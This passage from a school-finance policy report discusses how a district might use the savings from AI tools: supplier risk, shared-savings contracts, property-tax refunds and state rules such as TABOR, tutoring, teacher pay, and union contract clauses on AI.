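Sometimes the supplier fails. In 2023, the Los Angeles school district hired a small company called AllHere to build Ed, a chatbot for pupils and parents, under a contract worth up to $6 million over five years. The district launched Ed in March 2024. Within three months, AllHere ran short of money and put most of its staff on unpaid leave. The district, which had already paid about $3 million, then switched the chatbot off. AllHere later went bankrupt, and federal prosecutors charged its founder with defrauding investors. They alleged that the company had claimed about $3.7 million in revenue for 2020 when it had earned about $11,000.

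Los Angeles could have lost less by paying only for parts of the system that worked and checking the company's accounts first. A district that had already cut positions in anticipation of a new tool would be worse off, because it would also have to rehire people.

### Sharing savings with the supplier

School districts can already tie a supplier's pay to results through an energy performance contract. An energy company installs better lighting, boilers or controls, and the district pays for them out of the savings on its energy bills. In the *shared-savings* version, the company usually finances the equipment and receives a stated percentage of the savings for a set number of years, after which the district keeps all of them. In another common version, the company guarantees a minimum saving and pays the district the difference if the savings fall short.

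The two sides have to agree on how much energy the buildings would have used otherwise. The usual calculation is

saving = (baseline use − actual use ± adjustments) × energy price

Suppose a school used 1 million kilowatt-hours in the year before new equipment was installed and 800,000 in the year after. If milder weather alone would have lowered its use by 50,000, the equipment saved 150,000. At 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is worth $18,000. A company entitled to 60 percent of the savings would receive $10,800, and the school would keep $7,200.

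The invented district could pay for its office software in the same way. The table compares its fixed license fee with a contract that gives the supplier 30 percent of the pay the district saves by closing posts.

| Office posts closed | Pay saved | Left with a $120,000 fee | Left with a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | −$120,000 | $0 |
| 3 | $210,000 | $90,000 | $147,000 |
| 6 | $420,000 | $300,000 | $294,000 |
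| 9 | $630,000 | $510,000 | $441,000 |

If everything goes as planned, the two contracts leave the district with almost the same amount. The shared contract costs the district $69,000 more than the other if the software does unusually well, but $120,000 less if the software achieves nothing. This protection is useful to a district that can't easily judge what it is buying.

A baseline is harder to agree on for jobs than for energy. If enrollment is falling, the district might have closed two of the posts anyway, and the supplier shouldn't be paid for those. The district also decides whether to close a post, so it could use the software every day, keep all its staff and owe nothing. A supplier would probably insist on a minimum fee. It would also have reason to press for job cuts and little reason to improve the tools that teachers use.

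Even energy savings can be overstated. In 2015, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that contractors' reports overstated the savings at 14 of the 20 federal energy projects it reviewed. One reason was that the reports calculated savings as if agencies had run and maintained the equipment as agreed, when they hadn't.

Shared-savings contracts therefore suit costs that appear on a meter or an invoice, such as electricity, overtime and outside translation. A lesson-planning tool saves teachers' time without reducing the district's spending, so the supplier would earn nothing under such a contract. The district instead has to decide how much it values the time saved, pay a fixed price, and find the money elsewhere in its budget.

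## Returning the savings to taxpayers

After cutting six office positions and paying for its AI licenses, the hypothetical district spends $300,000 a year less than before. The school board could return that money to the district's property taxpayers.

### The case for a refund

Taxpayers gave the district money to provide a certain service. If the service now costs $300,000 less and the district keeps collecting the old amount, the difference works like a tax increase that nobody voted for. A board with a good new use for the money can still openly ask taxpayers to fund it.

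Households also know their own needs better than a school board does. One family might spend its refund on dental care and another on a math tutor, but a board that keeps the money has to choose a few uses for everyone.

The strongest argument for returning the savings is that school districts face little pressure to control costs. A business that lets its costs rise loses customers to cheaper rivals, but a district has few rivals and most residents can't easily leave. If every saving stays in the budget, managers can spend it in small ways that nobody examines. Opponents of a 2026 Colorado measure to let the state keep more tax revenue made a similar argument. One legislator, quoted in Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers pass ballot measure asking voters to trade TABOR refunds* (2026), said voters had "no real guarantee" that the money would go where the measure's supporters promised.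 The Common Sense Institute, a research group critical of the measure, points out that Colorado districts' real spending per pupil has risen 21 percent since 2013 while test scores have fallen. That is weak evidence of waste, because the pandemic lowered scores across the country and nobody knows what they would have been with less money.

The fairness argument is also incomplete. If the invented district is typical, state and federal money paid more than half the cost of the six office posts, but a local tax cut would give local taxpayers the whole $300,000.

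### A lower levy, a rebate or a smaller increase

Suppose the district's levy is $72 million on $6 billion of taxable property, or $12 for every $1,000. The owner of a $250,000 home pays $3,000 a year.

If the board lowers the levy by $300,000, that owner's bill falls by $12.50. A levy cut suits a recurring saving because both repeat every year. But the board shouldn't cut the full amount at once. If it waits for office workers to leave instead of laying them off, an immediate $300,000 cut would leave it $280,000 short in the first year and $140,000 short in the second.

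A one-time rebate suits a one-time saving, such as $300,000 from selling an office the district no longer needs. If the board permanently lowered the levy because of that sale, it would have a budget shortfall the following year. The cheapest way to pay a rebate is usually a credit on the next tax bill, since printing and mailing thousands of $12.50 checks would use up a good part of the money.

The board can also return a recurring saving by raising the levy less than it had planned. Most districts need more money each year because wages rise. If the levy was due to rise by 3 percent, the saving would mean the homeowner's bill goes up by $77.50 instead of $90. The owner is $12.50 better off either way. A smaller increase is the easiest refund for a board to manage, but residents can't easily check it, because a board can always say it had planned a larger one. Publishing the budget forecast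 before counting any AI savings would help residents check.

### Who gains from a property-tax cut

A cut in the tax rate goes to property owners in proportion to what they own. Here is how $300,000 would divide if homeowners held half of the district's taxable property:

| Owners | Taxable property | Share of the tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Homeowners (12,000 homes) | $3 billion | $150,000 |
| Landlords | $1.2 billion | $60,000 |
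| Businesses | $1.8 billion | $90,000 |

The owner of a $1 million house gets $50 a year and the owner of a $125,000 apartment gets $6.25. Some landlords and business owners live elsewhere, so their share leaves the district. The federal government also gets a little of the money, because businesses deduct property tax from their taxable profit, and a lower property-tax bill means a smaller deduction. A corporation that pays the 21 percent federal rate keeps 79 cents of each dollar cut from that bill.

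Renters may get nothing from a tax cut for years. Rent depends on the supply of apartments and the demand for them, and a tax cut changes neither at first, so the landlord can keep the savings. Lower taxes make it more profitable to build apartments, and a larger supply would bring rents down, but only where land and zoning rules allow more building. In this example the amount is too small to matter much, since the landlord of a $150,000 apartment saves 63 cents a month.

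### How a tax cut raises house prices

A buyer choosing between two identical houses will pay more for the one with the lower tax bill. Economists call this *capitalization*, because the price of the house rises by some or all of the present value of the future tax savings. If the savings last forever, that value is

V = s/r

where s is the yearly saving and r is the interest rate a buyer could earn on other investments. A saving of $12.50 a year at 5 percent is worth $250. If buyers expect the cut to last only ten years, it is worth about $97.

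Whoever owns the house when buyers learn of the cut gains the $250, even if they sell the next day. The next owner gains nothing, because they pay $250 more for the house and get lower tax bills worth $250. A lasting tax cut therefore benefits current owners and does little for the young families who will buy from them, though those families are more likely to have children in the schools. A one-time rebate doesn't raise house prices, since a later buyer won't receive it.

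In practice, house prices seem to reflect most, but not all, of a difference in property tax. The economist Wallace Oates compared 53 towns in New Jersey in 1969 and found that prices reflected about two-thirds of the difference. Kenneth Rosen studied the San Francisco Bay Area after California's Proposition 13 cut property taxes in 1978, and found that each dollar off a yearly bill added about $7 to the price of a home. Mortgage rates were then around 10 percent, at which full capitalization would have added about $10, so prices reflected about 70 percent of the cut, close to Oates's estimate. If two-thirds is right, the $12.50 cut adds about $167 to the price of the $250,000 house.

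These estimates hold the quality of local services constant. Oates also found that people paid more for houses where schools spent more, so a tax cut that makes the schools worse may not raise house prices. A tax cut funded by AI savings should raise them if the schools stay as good as before.

### Colorado's refund rule

Colorado has the best-known refund rule in the country, the Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR), which voters added to the state constitution in 1992. It lets a district's property tax revenue grow each year by inflation plus "local growth," which for schools means the change in enrollment, according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Colorado Taxpayer's Bill of Rights (TABOR)*. If prices rise 3 percent and enrollment falls 2 percent, revenue can grow 1 percent. The district must refund any excess the following year unless its voters let it keep the money.

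Voters in 175 of Colorado's 178 districts gave that permission by waiving the limit between 1995 and 2006, according to the Colorado Supreme Court's *Mesa County Bd. of County Comm’rs v. State of Colorado* (2009). The waiver in Steamboat Springs didn't cover property tax.

Even a district without a waiver could probably keep its savings from AI. TABOR limits revenue, and a district that spends less on office work still collects as much tax as before. TABOR also counts money added to reserves as spending, so a district that puts the savings in reserve hasn't reduced its spending under the rule.

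Under a limit added by a 2024 law, school property taxes across the state may generally grow by no more than 12 percent over each two-year assessment cycle, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Waiving this limit requires a statewide vote rather than a vote in a single district (*Colo. Rev. Stat. § 29-1-1704*).

In November 2026, Coloradans voted 57 percent to 43 for Proposition NN, which raises the amount of revenue the state can keep instead of refunding to taxpayers by $4.6 billion. *Two Successful Ballot Measures Reverse Years of Education Funding Failures in Colorado* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the state could keep about $500 million more next year, and that at least half of the extra money must go to schools for the first ten years. In May, *SB 26-135* (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, 2026) gave two estimates of the refunds that taxpayers would lose in 2026–27: $136 million from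 the legislature's economists and $571 million from the governor's budget office.

Colorado Politics cites an estimate that each taxpayer would give up $7,381 in refunds by 2036–37, or about $670 a year. The measure's sponsor objected that the estimate assumes no recession. Either way, the sum is far larger than any refund the invented district could pay from its AI savings.

Colorado's votes weaken the claim that a district keeping extra money is imposing a tax nobody agreed to. But voters rejected a similar measure, Proposition CC, in 2019, and the analysts Gonzales interviewed attribute the 2026 result partly to strong Democratic turnout. Voters that day approved only about 60 percent of 33 local school tax measures, according to Focal News' *Colorado Voters Approve Most School Tax Measures* (2026). Voters in Jefferson County and Douglas County, two of the state's largest districts, rejected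 theirs.

### Limits on cash balances in Ohio and New York

A state can also limit how much cash a district holds. In 2025, the Ohio House passed a budget that would have capped a district's cash balance at 30 percent of its yearly operating spending and used the excess to lower property taxes. Supporters said districts were holding taxpayers' money without using it.

Districts replied that they need large balances because of how Ohio's levies work. Many levies raise about the same amount every year, while costs keep rising. Suppose a levy raises $10 million a year for five years, and the costs it covers rise steadily from $9 million to $11 million. The district has $1.5 million left over after the third year and nothing after the fifth. If the state returned that $1.5 million to taxpayers after the third year, the district would run out of money before the levy ended.

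The cap did not become law that year. A law signed in December 2025 took a different approach and lets county budget commissions reduce a levy that they judge to be excessive. The wider dispute over property taxes continued in 2026. Legislators had introduced dozens of bills by July but passed only a few, according to Ingles (2026), in *Ohio lawmakers say they've made property tax changes, but more bills remain*. A petition to abolish property taxes altogether failed to qualify for the November ballot, as Morris (2026) reported in *If Ohio ends property taxes, where will schools get their funding?*

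*Ohio schools are proposing more income taxes* (Bolton, 2026) reports that school income taxes outnumbered school property taxes on the year's ballots for the first time in recent history. Relying more on income taxes would change who gets a refund. A cut in a school income tax goes to residents with taxable income, including renters, but not to a company that owns a warehouse in the district.

New York already caps the unspent, uncommitted money a school district can hold at 4 percent of its next budget, and the district has to use anything above that to lower its levy. For the invented district, the limit would be $6.4 million. If it already held that much and left the $300,000 unspent, it would have to return the $300,000 to taxpayers. It could avoid this by spending the money or moving it into a reserve that state law allows, such as one for repairs. State auditors regularly find districts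 over the limit, often because the districts budgeted for more spending than they needed.

New York's rule applies to savings that a board leaves idle, and Colorado's to revenue that grows too fast. Neither requires a district to measure its savings from AI and return them to taxpayers.

### When state aid falls with spending

State aid formulas can take back part of a saving before a board has a chance to return it. Many states base most of their aid on enrollment and local property wealth, and a district keeps that money if it becomes more efficient. But states also reimburse part of what districts actually spend on certain things, such as school buses. If a district saves S dollars and the state pays a share m of the cost, then

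local saving = S × (1 − m)

Suppose AI plans better bus routes and cuts costs by $100,000 in a state that pays 60 percent of busing costs. The district's aid falls by $60,000, leaving $40,000 for local taxpayers. New York pays some districts as much as 90 percent of their approved busing costs, and a district at that rate would keep only $10,000. State taxpayers gain the rest, but a local board has little reason to pursue it.

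A state funding formula can also make other taxpayers pay for a local tax cut. Colorado sets each district's basic funding per pupil, and the state pays whatever the local property tax doesn't cover. Until 2007, the state education department applied TABOR's limit even in districts that had waived it. A district that kept more local tax than the limit allowed lost state aid equal to the excess, so most districts cut their rates. The Colorado Supreme Court found that the average rate fell from 38 mills ($38 per $1,000 of taxable value) in 1993–94 to 21 in 2006–07. The state's share of basic school funding rose from 53 to 64 percent.

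The 2024 law had a smaller effect of the same kind, because it lowered the share of a home's value that districts can tax. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 24B-1001 Revised Fiscal Note* (2024), written shortly before the law passed, estimated that districts would lose $135.9 million in property tax for 2025 and get $83.2 million of it back in state aid.

### Federal penalties for spending less

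Federal *maintenance-of-effort* rules require districts that receive certain grants to keep up their own spending. Under the strictest of these rules, in the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a district generally can't spend less state and local money on special education than it did the year before. The district can meet this test using either total spending or spending per disabled pupil, and can count either local money alone or local and state money together.

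Suppose the district pays a contractor $100,000 a year to prepare special education paperwork, and AI makes the contractor unnecessary. If the board uses the $100,000 to lower taxes and the district fails all four versions of the test, the state owes the federal government $100,000 or the amount of the district's federal special education grant, whichever is smaller. The state can recover that money from the district, which would cancel the first year's saving.

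The law has exceptions that let spending fall if special education staff retire or resign, if fewer disabled children enroll, or if a child who needed an exceptionally expensive program leaves, but it has none for doing the same work more cheaply. The safest course is to spend such a saving on other help for disabled pupils, such as more hours of speech therapy, and to fund any tax cut from elsewhere in the budget.

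A looser rule covers several other federal school grants, including the main one for poor children. A district can lose part of those grants if its state and local spending falls below 90 percent of the previous year's, so a saving of 0.2 percent of the budget is far too small to trigger that loss.

### Objections to a refund

Spending the $300,000 on three teachers is better than refunding it only if the teachers are worth more than $300,000 to the people paying for them, which depends on how much pupils gain from extra school spending. A refund of $12.50 a year may make little difference to a household, but $300,000 is also a small sum for the district, at $30 a pupil, and dividing the money among many households doesn't reduce its total value. The small amounts do count against any refund that is expensive to administer.

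A second objection is that the money is distributed according to property rather than need. In Colorado, for example, tax rates fell most where property values rose fastest. By 2021 the ski resort of Aspen charged 4.4 mills, while the much poorer city of Pueblo charged 27, according to the Common Sense Institute (2021). With 7.15 percent of a home's value taxable, the owner of a $500,000 house paid about $965 in Pueblo and $157 in Aspen, which still received state aid.

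Giving more back to people who paid more tax is fair to owners, but it leaves out renters who paid part of the tax through their rent. Where state law allows, an equal credit for every home would give owners of cheap houses more than a refund based on tax paid. In the example, dividing the homeowners' $150,000 equally would give each $12.50, whether their home was worth $125,000 or $1 million. Colorado also pays for property-tax relief for some older homeowners, disabled veterans and spouses of service members who died, but a local board usually can't create a program like that by itself.

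The most serious objection is that tax cuts are hard to reverse. A 2007 Colorado law stopped the fall in school tax rates, but the legislature didn't start reversing the mistaken cuts until 2020. In 2021, the Colorado Supreme Court let the state raise the rates without another vote because local voters had already waived the limit (*In re: Interrogatory on House Bill 21-1164*). The increases can't exceed one mill a year, so some districts won't return to their proper rates until 2040.

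A school board has more reason than most to worry about this, because its saving depends on a supplier. If the software company raises its price by $50,000 after the board has lowered the levy by the full $300,000, the board has to raise taxes or cut something. To avoid that, it could lower the levy by only $200,000 until the next contract is signed, or leave the official tax rate alone and give a temporary credit, if state law lets it end the credit without a vote. New York limits how fast levies can grow, but a district that collects less than the limit can carry the unused room forward, up to 1.5 percent of its levy. The $300,000 is about 0.4 percent of the invented district's levy, so the board could return it one year and still collect it the next.

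## Keeping the savings in schools: teaching, pay or workload

A school board that keeps the $300,000 still has to decide who should benefit from it. One view is that pupils should, because taxpayers gave the district the money to teach them. Another is that staff should, through higher pay or a lighter workload, because a new tool saves nothing until staff change how they work. The same disagreement applies to the hours teachers save. In the invented district, those hours are worth much more than the cash, and the board can decide how to use them without changing its budget.

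### What extra money does for pupils

Schools with extra money often have pupils with greater needs, so simply comparing spending and test scores can make money look useless. Jackson and Mackevicius avoided this problem in *What Impacts Can We Expect from School Spending Policy?* (2024) by combining only studies in which spending changed for an outside reason, such as a court order, a new state formula or a close vote on a school tax. An earlier version, *The Distribution of School Spending Impacts*, covers all 31 studies they knew of that met this standard. They converted every result to the effect of spending $1,000 more per pupil each year for four years, and gave more weight to the more precise studies.

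On average, the extra spending raised test scores by 0.0316 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to just past the 51st. It also raised the share of pupils who went to college by 2.8 percentage points. For 1,000 pupils, that is 28 more college students at a cost of $4 million.

Results vary widely between policies. Jackson and Mackevicius attribute 76 to 88 percent of the variation between studies to real differences in what the money achieved, and the rest to chance. They estimate that a policy of this kind improves results more than 90 percent of the time, and that the true effects roughly follow a normal curve. If one policy in ten failed to raise test scores, about two-thirds of policies would raise them by 0.007 to 0.056 standard deviations. A district near the top of that range would get eight times as much for its money as one near the bottom.

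Critics question how Jackson sorted the studies. According to the Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative research group, he produced six versions of the review for different court cases and changed whether he included or how he described 22 of 37 studies. Researchers often make some changes when they revise a paper, but this many are a reason to look for a second opinion. The economist Eric Hanushek has long doubted that more money improves schools. Yet *Making Money Matter* (2023), a brief from the school-choice group ExcelinEd, reports that he and Danielle Handel found an average gain of 0.056 standard deviations, which is larger than Jackson's. So the positive average probably doesn't depend on Jackson's choices.

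Federal pandemic aid provides more recent evidence. Congress gave schools about $190 billion, and the formula sent some districts much more than others with similar pupils. In 2024, two research teams, one including Dan Goldhaber and Grace Falken and the other including Thomas Kane and Sean Reardon, used those differences to estimate the aid's effect on test scores. Both found that $1,000 per pupil raised math scores by a little under 0.01 standard deviations, while the reading results were less certain. The math gain is close to 0.008, a quarter of Jackson and Mackevicius's four-year effect, so the aid seems to have helped math about as much as earlier spending increases did, even though districts had to spend it in a hurry.

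### Comparing schools with a refund

The *marginal value of public funds* puts school spending and tax refunds on the same scale. It is the benefit to recipients of a policy per dollar of its net cost to government:

W / (C − T)

W is the most the recipients would pay for the benefit, C is the policy's initial cost, and T is the extra tax governments later collect because of it. A household values a $100 refund at $100, and the refund costs the government $100, so its value is 100/100, or 1, unless it changes how people behave. Suppose the government instead spends $100 on a child who later earns $200 more, in today's money, and pays $40 of that in tax. The child keeps $160 and the net cost is $60, so the value is 160/60, or about 2.7.

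In *A Unified Welfare Analysis of Government Policies*, Hendren and Sprung-Keyser (2020) calculated this figure for 133 American policies from the past half-century. Investments in the health and education of low-income children averaged more than 5, and many paid for themselves through later taxes. Most policies for adults were between 0.5 and 2. Values were high for children of all ages, so the case for spending on them extends beyond preschool. A board would have to care five times as much about a dollar for a taxpayer as about a dollar for a child to prefer a refund to a policy with a value of 5.

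A district can't assume its own spending is worth 5, though, because that average comes from programs for poor children, including preschools, while a district's general budget serves all its pupils. Jackson and Mackevicius also found smaller effects for better-off pupils.

Their college figure allows a rough test. The formula gives more than 1 whenever the total gain, W + T, exceeds the original cost, C. At $4,000 per pupil and 2.8 more college students per 100 pupils, each additional college student costs about $143,000. If nobody else benefited, school spending would beat a refund only if going to college raised that student's lifetime earnings by more than $143,000 in today's money, after subtracting the cost of college.

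Someone who finishes a degree may well gain that much, but about four in ten students who start college don't finish within six years. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out students who learned more without changing their college plans. Average school spending is therefore probably worth more than a refund, but by much less than five to one.

A school board that counts only its own residents also has a weaker reason to spend than a national government would. Most of the later tax goes to the federal and state governments, so the district never gets its money back, and some of the pupils will move away.

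### Whether the average applies to $30 a pupil

The invented district has $30 a pupil, or 3 percent of the amount in the standard comparison. If the effect shrinks in proportion, four years of the extra money would raise college-going by 0.084 percentage points, which is less than one student in a graduating class of 750. The gain might be real, but the district could never detect it in its own results.

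The effect of $30 a pupil may be proportionally smaller than the effects in the studies, because many of the policies studied were large enough to change how a school worked, while $30 a pupil could all go to supplies and small repairs. PPIC's *Understanding the Effects of School Funding*, a report on California schools, warns that large hiring programs, like the state's class-size cuts in the 1990s, can leave schools with less experienced and less qualified teachers for a while, but a district that hires three teachers is unlikely to have that problem.

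The average also includes both good and bad purchases, so a board may be able to choose something better. Since the pandemic, many districts have chosen tutoring. Matthew Kraft, Beth Schueler and Grace Falken reviewed 265 randomized trials in 2024 and found an average gain of about 0.4 standard deviations, but only about 0.16 in programs with more than 1,000 pupils. In Nashville, which ran a large program in its own schools, reading scores rose by 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations and math scores didn't detectably change. Gains were also small in a University of Chicago-led study of several districts, partly because pupils got far fewer hours of tutoring than planned.

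If a year of tutoring costs $1,500 a pupil, the district can pay to tutor 200 pupils. The table compares the gains from tutoring, in standard deviations, with those from a year of ordinary spending of the same amount.

| Use of $300,000 | Pupils who benefit | Gain for each | Average gain for all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary school spending | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Tutoring, with the average result for large programs | 200 | 0.16 | 0.0032 |
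| Tutoring, with a result like Nashville's in reading | 200 | 0.06 | 0.0012 |

Even with the weaker result, tutoring produces about five times the gain per dollar. Some of that advantage may not be real, because tutoring trials often test exactly what the tutors taught, and nobody knows how much of the gain lasts. Tutoring also leaves 9,800 pupils with nothing. Still, a small sum probably does more when a district spends it on a few pupils who are behind.

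AI may also improve tutoring. In a 2024 trial at Stanford, about 900 tutors taught 1,800 pupils, and half of the tutors had an AI assistant that suggested what to ask or explain next. Pupils whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for pupils of the lowest-rated tutors. The tool cost about $20 per tutor a year. In the Turkish experiment on AI and lesson planning, by contrast, the pupils of weaker teachers did worse. The difference may be that the tutors got help, and could react to it, while working with a pupil.

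### Better pay for staff

The first reason to pay staff a share of the savings is that the district needs their cooperation. Teachers can ignore a new tool, or use it without reporting the time it saves. If the district keeps all the time and money saved, it makes sense for them to stay quiet. A share of the savings, like the bonus New York paid its sanitation workers, would give teachers a reason to report the time they save.

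Higher pay may also keep teachers in the job. From 2001 to 2004, North Carolina paid an extra $1,800 a year to qualified math, science and special education teachers in schools with many poor or low-scoring pupils. Charles Clotfelter and colleagues (2008) found that the bonus reduced departures among those teachers by 17 percent. In England, Sam Sims and Asma Benhenda (2022) found that payments worth about 8 percent of salary made math and physics teachers 23 percent less likely to leave state schools. Matthew Hendricks (2014) found that raises in Texas reduced departures most among new teachers and had no effect on those with about 19 years of experience.

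These results support paying larger bonuses to fewer people. Split equally, $300,000 comes to $462 per teacher, less than half a percent of what each one costs the district. Bonuses like North Carolina's would be about $3,300 each in today's money, so the same sum would pay for 91 of them. If a fifth of those 91 teachers would otherwise leave each year, the bonus would reduce departures from 18 to 15, and the district would spend about $100,000 for each additional teacher who stayed.

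That is far more than the cost of finding a replacement, which the Learning Policy Institute, an education research group, estimates at up to about $25,000. Most of the return would have to come from better teaching. Matthew Ronfeldt, Susanna Loeb and James Wyckoff (2013) found that New York City pupils learned less in grades where many teachers had left, even when their own teacher had stayed. It is hard to say whether avoiding that loss is worth another $75,000 per teacher.

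A raise doesn't seem to improve the work of people who would have stayed anyway. Indonesia doubled the base pay of teachers who earned a certificate. In an experiment that gave some schools earlier access to the raise, teachers at those schools were happier and less likely to have second jobs, but their pupils learned no more than pupils at other schools.

Unions usually bargain over the whole pay scale, for reasons that go beyond retention. UTLA's *TA Summary* (2026) reports that the contract the Los Angeles teachers' union negotiated in April raised salaries by an average of 13.86 percent, partly to fix a scale on which some teachers got as little as 0.12 percent for another year of service. Raises were $8,035 for starting classroom teachers and $11,782 for those with 15 years. The Texas findings suggest that a district trying to keep as many teachers as possible would put more of the money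 near the start of the scale.

### What teachers' unions have asked for

*AI Is Changing Teaching, But Few Labor Contracts Reflect It* (Sparks, 2025) found that only a handful of districts had begun to address AI in their contracts as of August 2025. Talks in Ithaca, New York, had broken down partly because the union wanted to bar the district from replacing staff with generative AI. A district official said the board didn't want to "artificially hamstring" its successors while the technology was changing so fast. By May 2026, Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation" that year (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers' Union's AI Plan Seeks 'Big Tech Tax,' Elementary Screen Bans*).

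Most of the new contract language on AI and jobs protects positions. ISEA's *Use of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology (AI) in Education* (2026), a model contract article from Iowa's state teachers' union, would stop a district from cutting anyone's position, hours or pay as a direct result of adopting AI. It also says AI must not increase workloads. The Seattle Education Association's *SEA 2026 Artificial Intelligence Proposal #1* (2026) says productivity gains from AI "shall not be used as a basis for staffing reductions" or for higher expectations of staff.

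AFT's *Bargaining for the future* describes how the union in St. Paul, Minnesota, started with nearly the same demand as Iowa's model and settled for less. The district had said it couldn't promise that AI wouldn't lead to job losses. The contract bars the district from laying off union members "as an immediate and foreseeable result" of adopting AI, but allows it to leave a job empty when someone retires.

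The wording matters because the invented district gets all of its cash by closing six office posts as people leave. If its office workers had one of these clauses, the result would be:

| Clause | Can the district close the six posts? |
|---|---|
| Iowa model | No |
| Seattle union's proposal | Only with the union's written agreement |
| Los Angeles contract | Only with the union's written agreement |
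| St. Paul contract | Yes, as people leave |

The Los Angeles contract covers teachers, counselors and similar staff, so it wouldn't protect most office workers there. The Seattle proposal did include office workers.

A clause like Iowa's would leave the district with no cash saving and a $120,000 software bill. Since the model also rules out heavier workloads, staff would keep almost the whole gain as time. Taxpayers would then pay for a tool that mainly makes public jobs easier. That may be worth doing if it keeps good people, but a board should recognize it as a cost. The Los Angeles and Seattle wording is more flexible because a union with the power to refuse can agree in return for something. None of these clauses specifies what the union should get in return or gives staff a stated share of the savings.

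It isn't clear how much of its proposal the Seattle union won. Seattle Public Schools' *SPS/SEA Bargaining Updates* (2026) says the tentative agreement on AI protects privacy, fairness and human judgment, but doesn't mention staffing or workload. The full contract, which averted a strike in September, raises pay by nearly 9 percent over three years, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle teachers strike avoided after contract agreement reached*.

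Other unions are more worried about AI itself. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech Campaign Toolkit* (2026) calls for a moratorium on generative AI products that pupils use. In the toolkit, the local union in Somerville lists dangers that include faster work "leading to increased workloads/caseloads." For example, a speech therapist who writes reports in half the time could end up with more children to treat.

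The AFT has also negotiated directly with suppliers, announcing agreements with Microsoft in September 2026 and Anthropic in November. AFT (2026) describes the Anthropic agreement as covering safety, privacy and transparency, not money. The union seeks a share of the suppliers' profits separately, through a proposed federal tax on large technology companies to help people whose jobs AI disrupts.

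### How to use the time

In the English trial, the lesson planner Aila saved teachers 49 minutes a week. For an elementary teacher with 25 pupils, or for the invented district's 650 teachers together, that would allow any one of the following:

| Use of the time | What it provides | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| More feedback | About two more minutes a week for each pupil | All pupils |
| Small groups | One extra session a week for three pupils | Pupils who need help |
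| Shorter hours | About 30 hours a year for each teacher | Teachers |
| More duties | 530 hours of supervision a week, the work of about 15 aides | Whoever gets the aides' pay |

The small groups could help more pupils than the cash would. If teachers ran 650 sessions a week and each pupil attended three, about 650 pupils would get regular help, whereas the district could buy tutoring for 200. Teachers are also likely to know what their own pupils have misunderstood.

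Teachers can use saved time to teach small groups only if it falls when pupils are available. A teacher who saves 49 minutes on a Sunday evening can use them to comment on essays but not to teach a small group. To make time for small groups, the district would have to add a session to the school day and let the teacher do less work at home. Total hours would stay the same, but the teacher would lose some control over when to work, and many contracts would require the district to bargain over the change.

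The last row shows why unions want workload clauses. If aides cost $40,000 a year each, replacing 15 of them with teachers on lunch and playground duty would save about $600,000, twice what the district saves in its office. But it would also use up all the time that AI had saved teachers. The district would be using higher-paid staff for work that aides can do, and teachers would have little reason to look for other time-saving tools.

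If nobody decides how the saved time should be used, individual teachers decide for themselves, and many of them fill it with other work. A district that wants the time to reduce workloads probably has to protect it, for example by guaranteeing a planning period.

There is little causal evidence on whether protected planning time keeps teachers in the job or helps pupils. England has guaranteed teachers a tenth of their timetabled teaching hours for planning and marking since 2005, but the rule began everywhere at once, which left no comparison group. Workload is still one of the most common reasons teachers there give for leaving, though more might have left without the rule.

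Unions and districts already bargain over planning time. The Los Angeles contract gives some special education teachers ten planning days. In Seattle, the union proposed keeping at least one planning period a day for secondary school staff (Seattle Education Association, 2026), and the district offered to hold mandatory staff meetings three times a month instead of every week. If each meeting lasts an hour, the district's offer would free about ten hours a year for each employee, a third of what Aila would save, without any software.

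### Whether kept money becomes extra posts

Critics of keeping the savings in schools expect districts to spend the money on more staff, whether or not pupils need them. California Insider's *Why Public Schools Have More Staff, Fewer Students* reports the main figures, which come from the Edunomics Lab, a school-finance research center at Georgetown University. Between 2015 and 2025, American public schools lost about 900,500 pupils (1.9 percent) and added more than 700,000 staff (11.8 percent), going from roughly eight pupils per employee to seven.

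Staffing has also outpaced enrollment where schools are growing. Over about a decade, the number of pupils in Texas grew 7 percent while the number of school employees grew 16 percent, according to KQED. The economist Ben Scafidi examined every American district from 1998 to 2019. He found that districts losing pupils tended to end up with more money and staff per remaining pupil, according to his interview in Education Next's *School Districts with Declining Enrollments Have Higher Funding, More Staff Per Pupil*.

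More staff can also mean lower pay. *Wisconsin public schools have record staffing, declining enrollment*, from the conservative Institute for Reforming Government, argues that adding staff while enrollment falls holds down teachers' salaries. If schools nationally had kept the number of staff they had in 2015 and spent the same total on pay, each person could have earned 11.8 percent more. The real figure would be lower, because many of the added staff are aides who earn less than teachers. Even so, when a union asks for both more posts and higher pay, the two demands compete for the same money.

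Part of the reply is that districts were hiring for a growing number of pupils in the first few years of the Edunomics period, and later had temporary federal aid to spend. Education Week (2026) reports that enrollment rose until 2019 and fell only after the pandemic began.

Districts also find it hard to cut staff in proportion to pupils. Wisconsin Policy Forum's *More K-12 Staff for Fewer Students* points out that enrollment losses are usually spread across grades and buildings. If a school has 66 third graders in three classes and loses six of them, the average class falls from 22 pupils to 20. With a limit of 25 per class, the school still needs three teachers. This explains why districts don't cut posts quickly, but not why they add them.

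Special education explains some of the added staff. In Wisconsin, the share of first graders with a special education plan rose from 12 percent in 2010 to 19 percent in 2026. Nationally, the number of pupils receiving special education grew from 6.4 million to 7.5 million in the decade to 2022–23. More of these pupils now spend most of the day in ordinary classrooms, and some need an aide beside them. American Experiment's *New tool tracks K-12 staffing changes by district* reports that Minnesota schools added the equivalent of 6,553 full-time employees between 2018–19 and 2024–25, about 40 percent of them paraprofessionals, the classroom aides who often do this work.

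Special education can't be the whole explanation for the growth in school staffing, though. Education Next's *The Propulsive Growth of Non-Teaching School Staff* finds that special education staffing has grown at about the same pace as school staffing overall. If special education were the only cause, its staff would have grown much faster than other staff.

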